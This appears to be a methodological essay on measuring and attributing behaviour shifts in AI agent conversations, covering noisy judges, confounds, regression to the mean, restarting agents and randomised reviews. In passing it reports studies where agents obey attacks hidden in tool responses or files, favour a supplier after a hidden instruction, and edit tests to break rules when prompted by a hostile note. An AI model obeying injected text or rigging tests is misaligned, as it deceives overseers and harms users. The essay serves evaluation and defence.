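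Pooling works best when the change comes at the same turn in every transcript, as with a scheduled reminder. It measures the average change across the group, so a large change in one transcript can be hard to detect. If accuracy falls by 0.5 in one of six transcripts and stays the same in the others, the average falls by only 0.08, and the monitor will probably miss the drop.

Whether extra transcripts are better than longer ones depends on the type of shift. In the 40-turn regression with independent noise, adding a second transcript reduces the standard errors of both the level change and the slope change by a factor of 1.4. Doubling the length to 80 turns does the same for the level change but reduces the slope change's standard error by a factor of 2.8, because the turns also span a wider range. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024)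 found a similar difference in simulations of school test scores, where power to detect a level change depended mostly on the number of pupils and power to detect a slope change depended mostly on the number of time points.

### Scoring the same turn again

An operator with only one transcript can reduce a judge model's random error, which can be considerable, by having it score each reply several times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two similar answers, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts went against the majority for that pair. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

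Reducing the judge's random error helps more when the judge contributes more of the turn-to-turn noise. Kaplan put the scorer's share of the variance at 2–16% when comparing versions of two small models. At a 16% share in a transcript, removing all of the judge's random error would lower the smallest detectable level change only from 1.8 to 1.6 standard deviations. At a 50% share, the smallest detectable change would fall to 1.25 standard deviations.

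Those calculations assume independent turns. Suppose half the variance is judge error and the other half is noise with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. Removing the judge error then reduces the standard error of a long average by only about 5%, because the autocorrelated noise causes most of the uncertainty. It also makes the scores look more autocorrelated.

Rating each of 40 replies five times does not add turns to the transcript. Treating the 200 ratings as independent observations is a form of the pseudoreplication that Schessl describes, and it makes the estimated standard error too small. In the 40-turn example, the smallest detectable jump would appear to fall from 1.8 to 0.8 standard deviations even if all five ratings of each reply were identical. The analyst should average the ratings for each turn before fitting the regression.

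Repeated scoring also doesn't remove the judge's bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Variation between repeats accounted for 7.8% of total variance, compared with 16.7% for differences in the judges' severity and 14.3% for their differing reactions to particular essays. Constant severity cancels out when the analyst compares scores before and after an event, but a judge's preference for a certain style may not. If a reminder makes replies more formal and the judge favours formal writing, the score can jump even though the substance hasn't improved, and averaging repeated ratings will only give a more precise estimate of that misleading jump.

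The operator can also regenerate the reply at each turn from the same context, if the harness can restore it. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for benchmark averages that shows what each kind of repetition can reduce. Applied to n independent turns, with m replies per turn and K judges scoring each reply, the random part of the variance is:

σ²(turns)/n + σ²(replies)/(nm) + σ²(scoring)/(nmK)

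Adding judges reduces only the last term, adding replies reduces the last two, and only adding turns reduces all three. Wang (2025) makes the same distinction for benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where repeated answers to the same questions can't remove the uncertainty from sampling those questions.

Regenerating replies helps most when the model could easily have answered differently. In Şenol's example, three replies per turn could lower the one-look limit from 0.24 to about 0.14 if every reply independently had the same 80% chance of being correct. If the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, the extra replies add nothing. Zhu and colleagues estimated almost no variation between regenerated replies for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a general conversation benchmark, so the gain may be small for strong models.

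Regenerating replies from the same context can also show how much their scores vary. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar control, asking the same question in five fresh conversations and comparing the variation with that over five turns of one conversation. If a score at turn 25 lies well outside the range of scores for replies regenerated from the context at turn 5, randomness in the model's output is unlikely to explain it, though a harder question from the user at turn 25 still might.

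## When can a shift be attributed to the intervention or attack?

Ruling out chance is only half of an argument about cause. To credit a reminder or blame an attack, the analyst must also assume that the earlier pattern would have continued without the event. The estimate at any later turn is really a sum:

estimated effect = true effect + (expected score without the event − projected score)

The assumption is that the part in brackets is zero. Data from one transcript cannot confirm this, and a smaller standard error only makes the estimate of the whole sum more precise.

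### Other explanations for a shift

The rival explanation for a shift is often a second event at the same turn as the intervention. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, call this the main threat to the design. Suppose a harness compresses a long conversation into a summary and repeats the original instructions at the same moment. The summary alone can change behaviour. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, continued an agent's work from 590 such points, with and without the summary. The agent's first action ran into about 11 more errors per 100 actions with the summary than without it. Someone analysing the transcript would attribute the combined effect of the summary and the repeated instructions to the instructions alone. If the operator controls the timing, inserting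 the instructions five turns after the summary would help separate the two effects.

*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* describes the same problem in public policy, where one shocking incident often prompts several reforms at once. If an operator responds to an incident by changing the prompt, the model and the agent's permissions in a single update, they can't tell which change worked.

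Drift that began before an intervention or attack can also look like its effect. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes researchers who credited national patient safety programmes with falls in hospital mortality that had other causes, including earlier trends. Similarly, if a reminder arrives while a coding agent is still learning its way around a codebase, an analyst could credit the reminder with improvement that would have happened anyway. Segmented regression adjusts for a straight trend, but not for one whose slope would have changed without the reminder. The remedies are a baseline long enough to show the shape of the trend and, if possible, a second run without the reminder.

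A change in scoring is harder to spot, because it looks the same on the plot as a change in behaviour. *Intro to Interrupted Time Series Designs* (Gregorich, 2026) lists this threat as "instrumentation". For example, if a reminder asks the agent to report which checks it has run, the judge model might start giving credit for checks the agent had been running all along. Counting the checks in the tool log would avoid this. More generally, the analyst should score every turn with the same version of the judge after the conversation ends, and remove the reminder from the text the judge reads.

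Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of uneven measurement. They asked whether attacks hidden in a service's responses led to more unsafe actions than attacks hidden in local files. They could find where the agent first read the attack in 97% of the service-response transcripts but only 69% of the local-file transcripts. Any difference in how often agents obeyed after reading an attack could therefore reflect which transcripts they could include, so they declared the comparison unusable.

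The task may also change at the same turn as the intervention. For example, a user might stop asking for research and start asking for a draft at turn 21, when the harness inserts its reminder for the new stage. Adding the type of request to the regression helps only if both types occur both before and after the reminder. If all the research requests come before it and all the drafting requests come after, no regression can separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the new task.

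An intervention can also change the task itself. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that a law requiring cycle helmets could reduce head injuries by protecting cyclists or by discouraging people from cycling. Similarly, a reminder to be careful might reduce failed tool calls only because the agent calls fewer tools. The analyst should therefore check the failure rate per call as well as the number of failures.

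Anticipation is less of a problem for agents than for people, because a model can't react to text it hasn't received. But if the user mentions at turn 15 that a supervisor will check everything from turn 21, the agent may become more careful at turn 15. The baseline then contains part of the effect, and the jump at turn 21 looks too small. The analyst should date the intervention from the announcement and, with enough data, give turns 15 to 20 their own segment.

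The event may also end the conversation early. If a hidden instruction at turn 20 makes the agent so unhelpful that the user leaves at turn 23, there are only a few scores after it. An operator who analyses only transcripts with at least ten turns after the event would discard the cases where the attack did the most damage. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, a study of recovery from errors, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept tasks that had ended before the scheduled intervention and carried their final results forward. That works for success or failure, but a turn-level score has no obvious value after the last turn, so it's better to report how the conversation ended as a separate outcome.

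### When a bad score triggers the intervention

Many harnesses intervene because something looks wrong, which creates a problem called regression to the mean. An extremely low score is usually low partly by chance, so the next score tends to be closer to normal even without an intervention.

Suppose a score averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, and the harness sends a reminder whenever the score falls below 65. The scores that trigger a reminder average about 61. Even if the reminder has no effect, the next score will average about 70 and the one after that about 75. Comparing the triggering score with the next one will therefore show an average improvement of about 9 points.

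The triggering score also distorts the baseline. Suppose the noise is independent, the first 19 scores average 80, and a score of 61 at turn 20 triggers a reminder that has no effect. That score makes the fitted baseline slope downwards, so the reminder seems to raise the score by about 4 points at turn 21 and 9 points by turn 40. Leaving the triggering score out of the regression removes the error in this example. With autocorrelated noise, leaving it out isn't enough, because the scores after the trigger start low and climb back, which can look like a drop followed by steady improvement.

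Lopez Bernal and colleagues write that modelling the earlier trend controls for regression to the mean. This claim is reasonable for a law that takes effect on a fixed date or a reminder sent on a fixed schedule, but not for a reminder triggered by the latest score. *Are We in Control?* lists as a key assumption of its main design that the outcome doesn't determine who receives the intervention, and a score-based trigger violates that assumption.

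The remedy is to compare runs that meet the same trigger but then receive different messages. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and a command-line tool that always returned an error. The trigger was met once the model had tried to use the tool at least five times and its uncertainty about its next token had risen by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The model worked on each of 50 tasks under six conditions, which differed only in the message that followed the trigger. The "reassuring" messages told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop.

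| Message after the trigger | Runs abandoned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33.2 |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 32.7 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 14% | 31.0 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | 26.7 |
| Reassuring, first person, words shuffled | 8% | 33.3 |

Any recovery that would have happened anyway should appear equally in every row, so regression to the mean can't explain the differences between rows. The model's uncertainty stayed high in the runs without a message, but fell after both reassuring messages. An analyst with only one treated transcript would have seen the fall but not known whether it would have happened anyway. The shuffled message is a useful extra control because it shows that an interruption containing the same words was not enough to lower uncertainty.

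It's less clear which feature of the successful message mattered. Santana and Vico conclude that the message had to be both reassuring and in the first person. But in a direct test, the combination did not increase abandonment by significantly more than the sum of the two features' separate effects (p = 0.107). They also acknowledge that "You can stop if you want" gives more direct permission than the impersonal version. The runs were matched by task but started afresh, so they could differ by chance before the trigger. The trigger fired in all five message conditions on only 36 of the 50 tasks, so the percentages include some runs where the model received no message. This probably makes the differences between messages look smaller than they were.

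### Comparison runs, placebo turns, reversals and staggered starts

A comparison run without the intervention or attack can account for another event that happened at the same time, but only if that event affected both runs. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore recommend a comparison series exposed to the same outside events and to none of its own. It doesn't need to have the same average score. For instance, a provider's model update would also affect a second run on the same day, but a change of subject by the first run's user would not. The intervention must not affect the comparison run either, as it could if the two agents share a memory file.

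*Are We in Control?* used simulated data to test several ways of including a comparison series. One of the most reliable was to subtract the comparison score from the treated score at each time point and analyse the differences as a single series. Adding a smooth curve over time reduced the bias when the two series had different trends. According to the paper, such mismatches often go undetected. The simulations covered only level changes.

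When an attack is suspected, behaviour it did not target can serve as a comparison within the same transcript. For example, if an agent reads a hidden instruction to favour one supplier, its ratings of the other suppliers can be the comparison series. General drift or a more demanding user could change all the ratings, but neither is likely to raise only the rating of the supplier named in the instruction.

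Placebo turns show how often the score jumps without the intervention, but they can't rule out that another event at the same turn as the intervention caused the shift.

In a reversal design, the experimenter removes the intervention and checks whether the behaviour returns to its earlier state. The harness might insert an instruction at turn 11, delete it at turn 21 and restore it at turn 31. If the score rises, falls and rises again at those turns, a rival explanation would require three coincidences in timing. *Standards of Evidence* recommends looking for such reversals when governments repeal and reinstate policies.

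Deleting the instruction doesn't remove the ten replies the agent wrote while following it. They stay in the context as examples to imitate, much as Tian's replacement models copied their predecessors' style. A score that stays high after turn 21 is therefore weak evidence about the cause, because the instruction may have had a lasting effect or something else may have raised the score at turn 11. Deleting the ten replies as well would remove the examples, but also any useful work they contained. Telling the agent to ignore the earlier instruction is a new intervention with its own effects.

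Staggering the start of an intervention makes it possible to test its effect without withdrawing it. *Intervening at the Setting Level to Prevent Behavioral Incidents* studied a programme for children's homes that five agencies began in 2010 and six others in 2011. If incidents fell after each start date, an outside event in one year would be a poor explanation. An operator could similarly insert a reminder at turn 10 in one run, turn 16 in another and turn 22 in a third.

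How reminders should be staggered across runs depends on the suspected alternative explanation. Giving them at different turn numbers helps if that explanation is tied to a position in the conversation, such as a summary at turn 16, while starting the runs at different times helps if it is a provider's update. Neither helps if low scores trigger the reminders, because regression to the mean could then produce an improvement right after the reminder in every run.

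### Restarting the agent from the same turn

An operator can restore a software agent to its state just before the event, run some copies with the event and others without it, and compare them, which is impossible with a patient or a city. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents by deleting one of ten retrieved documents and replaying the run from that step. The same method could test whether a web page with a hidden instruction changed an agent's recommendations.

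*Bridge Evidence* attributes any later difference to the deleted document alone. This is safe only if the agent would produce exactly the same text again with the document still in place. Most agents generate text partly at random, so each version of the transcript, with and without the document, needs to be continued several times.

Unedited copies are essential for comparison. Suppose an agent in a certain state fails 30% of the time, whatever it has read. An operator picks a failed transcript, deletes a suspicious page and reruns the agent once. The rerun has a 70% chance of success even if the page was harmless, so the deletion can appear to have fixed the failure. This is regression to the mean again, because the operator started from a failure. Unedited reruns would reveal it by also succeeding about 70% of the time.

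*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar problem in finding the step that caused a failure. Regenerating an early, irrelevant step also regenerates all later steps, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step seems to have an effect. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which regeneration still changes the outcome. Shah tested the method only on small artificial systems whose true causes were known.

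Restarting an agent from the same point with and without an intervention helps show whether the intervention caused a later failure. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 197 points at which a harness had replaced an agent's history with a summary, and ran nine continuations from each point with the summary and nine without. Of the 67 summaries in runs that had failed, 43 made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Another 27 summaries lowered the success rate in runs that had succeeded. With nine continuations on each side, the difference can have a standard error as large as 0.24, so some of the smaller changes are probably chance. Even so, a failure that follows a summary is weak evidence that the summary caused it.

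Xiao and colleagues tested an agent, Qwen3-14B, on simulated household tasks. In 106 tasks, they showed it an outdated description of its surroundings, then continued with and without an extra "look" action to refresh it. One continuation of each kind was enough because the model always picked its most probable token. The refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain was only 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0), although 27 individual outcomes changed.

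Not all of these changes came from the new information. In another set of tasks, the refresh turned ten failed runs into successes, and eight of those also succeeded when the harness hid the refresh's result from the agent. Any small change in the text may be enough to make such an agent act differently.

### What a restart estimates, and what breaks it

Restarting copies of the agent from just before the event, with and without the event, estimates its average effect on this agent from this point in this conversation. This method doesn't require projecting a trend. Another event at the same time doesn't bias the estimate if every copy receives it.

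Comparing replies generated with and without the intervention can also be more precise than a regression. If an operator generates 20 replies at turn 21 with the reminder and 20 without, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 0.32 times the standard deviation between replies, so a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations is detectable with 80% power. The 40-turn regression needed a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, even with independent noise. Autocorrelation is also not a problem, because each reply is generated without the others in its context.

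The effect an operator estimates depends on where they make the cut. Suppose an attack at turn 20 made the agent change some files, and at turn 25 the operator removes the attack from the history but leaves the files changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that this estimates only the direct effect of what the agent is shown, and may create a combination of history and files that could never occur. To estimate the total effect, the operator must restart from before the attack.

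*Thought Branches* (2025) found that sentences inserted into a model's reasoning often looked out of place when a person or another model had written them, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. A test of a suspected attack should therefore use the attacker's exact text.

*Ask Only When Needed* (2026) lists conditions for comparing branches: the operator can restore the state exactly, the environment behaves consistently in every branch, and the agent's stored memory stays fixed. A website that has changed since the original run breaks the second condition. Tools with real consequences also cause problems, because each branch could repeat an action such as issuing a refund. Shah used simulated tools for this reason.

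A restarted run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete, and comparing restarted copies with each other may not reveal the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

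The test used no language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so its practical importance for agents is uncertain. But it does show that comparing copies only with each other isn't enough. A comparison between two sets of copies from the same faulty restoration can be fair, yet its result may not apply to the transcript under investigation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend also comparing unedited copies with the original run. They note that the earlier study of 590 summaries had not measured whether its reconstructed states matched the originals.

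A live user is the hardest part to restore. The operator can replay the user's recorded messages, but these may stop making sense once the agent's replies change. A model can play the user instead, but the result describes the agent's behaviour with that model. The safest comparison is probably of the first reply after the event, which the agent writes before the user can react, though this doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

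### Randomising inside each run

An operator who expects to need causal evidence can build randomisation into the harness. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly decided whether to intervene at each eligible point in a run. In one experiment, whenever an agent proposed a tool call, a stronger model reviewed it with probability 1/2 before the harness executed it. The stronger model could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

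The coin toss that decides whether a call is reviewed is unrelated to drift, changes of task or unusually bad scores, so these affect reviewed and unreviewed calls equally on average. Even a trigger based on the score is acceptable if the harness tosses the coin after the trigger fires.

Sawarni and colleagues measured the effect on the final outcome, Y, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. For each decision they calculated:

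D = m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Here A is 1 if the coin flip assigned the call to review and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of review. A model trained on other runs predicts the expected outcome with review, m₁, and without it, m₀. If m₁ is 0.7, m₀ is 0.6, e is 0.5 and a reviewed call succeeds, D is 0.1 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.7. The average of D estimates the effect of review. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because e is known exactly.

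This average is the effect of a review when later reviews are still assigned at random. As *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains for medical trials of this type, the effect also depends on how often earlier interventions occurred. An operator who plans only one review needs to know the effect of that review when none follow. Sawarni and colleagues estimated this with a structural nested mean model, which subtracts the estimated effects of later reviews from the outcome. They used the same approach to estimate the gain from policies such as reviewing every order cancellation. These estimates also require that the model correctly describe how the effect varies with the situation.

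A simulated customer service experiment included 2,280 runs with each of two agents. Review improved GPT-5 nano's success rate both for calls that looked up information and for calls that changed records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all lookups was close to zero, but review helped with lookups of account details. The experiment also tested nine review policies directly with GPT-5 nano, using 456 new runs for each. All nine improved success, as the statistical model had predicted, and eight of the direct estimates fell within the model's 95% intervals.

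Another experiment randomised an attack on Qwen3.5 Flash as it worked on programming problems, some with contradictory tests. After each failed attempt, the agent received either a neutral note or a hostile one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The hostile note raised the share of runs with a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The two intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that the agent became easier to mislead. The effect differed more clearly by progress. It was 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests passed and 0.3 points when fewer than half did.

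Randomisation doesn't solve every problem. The team had to exclude 18 of the 1,236 programming runs because their outcomes were missing. In a third experiment, on phone tasks, they reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of tool calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the significant results are probably due to chance. The agents were also fairly small models.

Analysing a single transcript estimates the shift in the conversation the operator wants to explain, but the estimate depends on projecting the earlier trend past the intervention or attack. A randomised study doesn't need that projection, but it estimates an average effect over many runs. A randomisation test on a single transcript would have to use turn-level scores, because the transcript has only one final outcome.

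An average effect still gives some information about a single case. If a hostile note raises the violation rate from 10% to 20%, then at least half, and possibly all, of the violations that follow such a note would not have happened without it. The average can't show whether the violation in a particular transcript is one of these.
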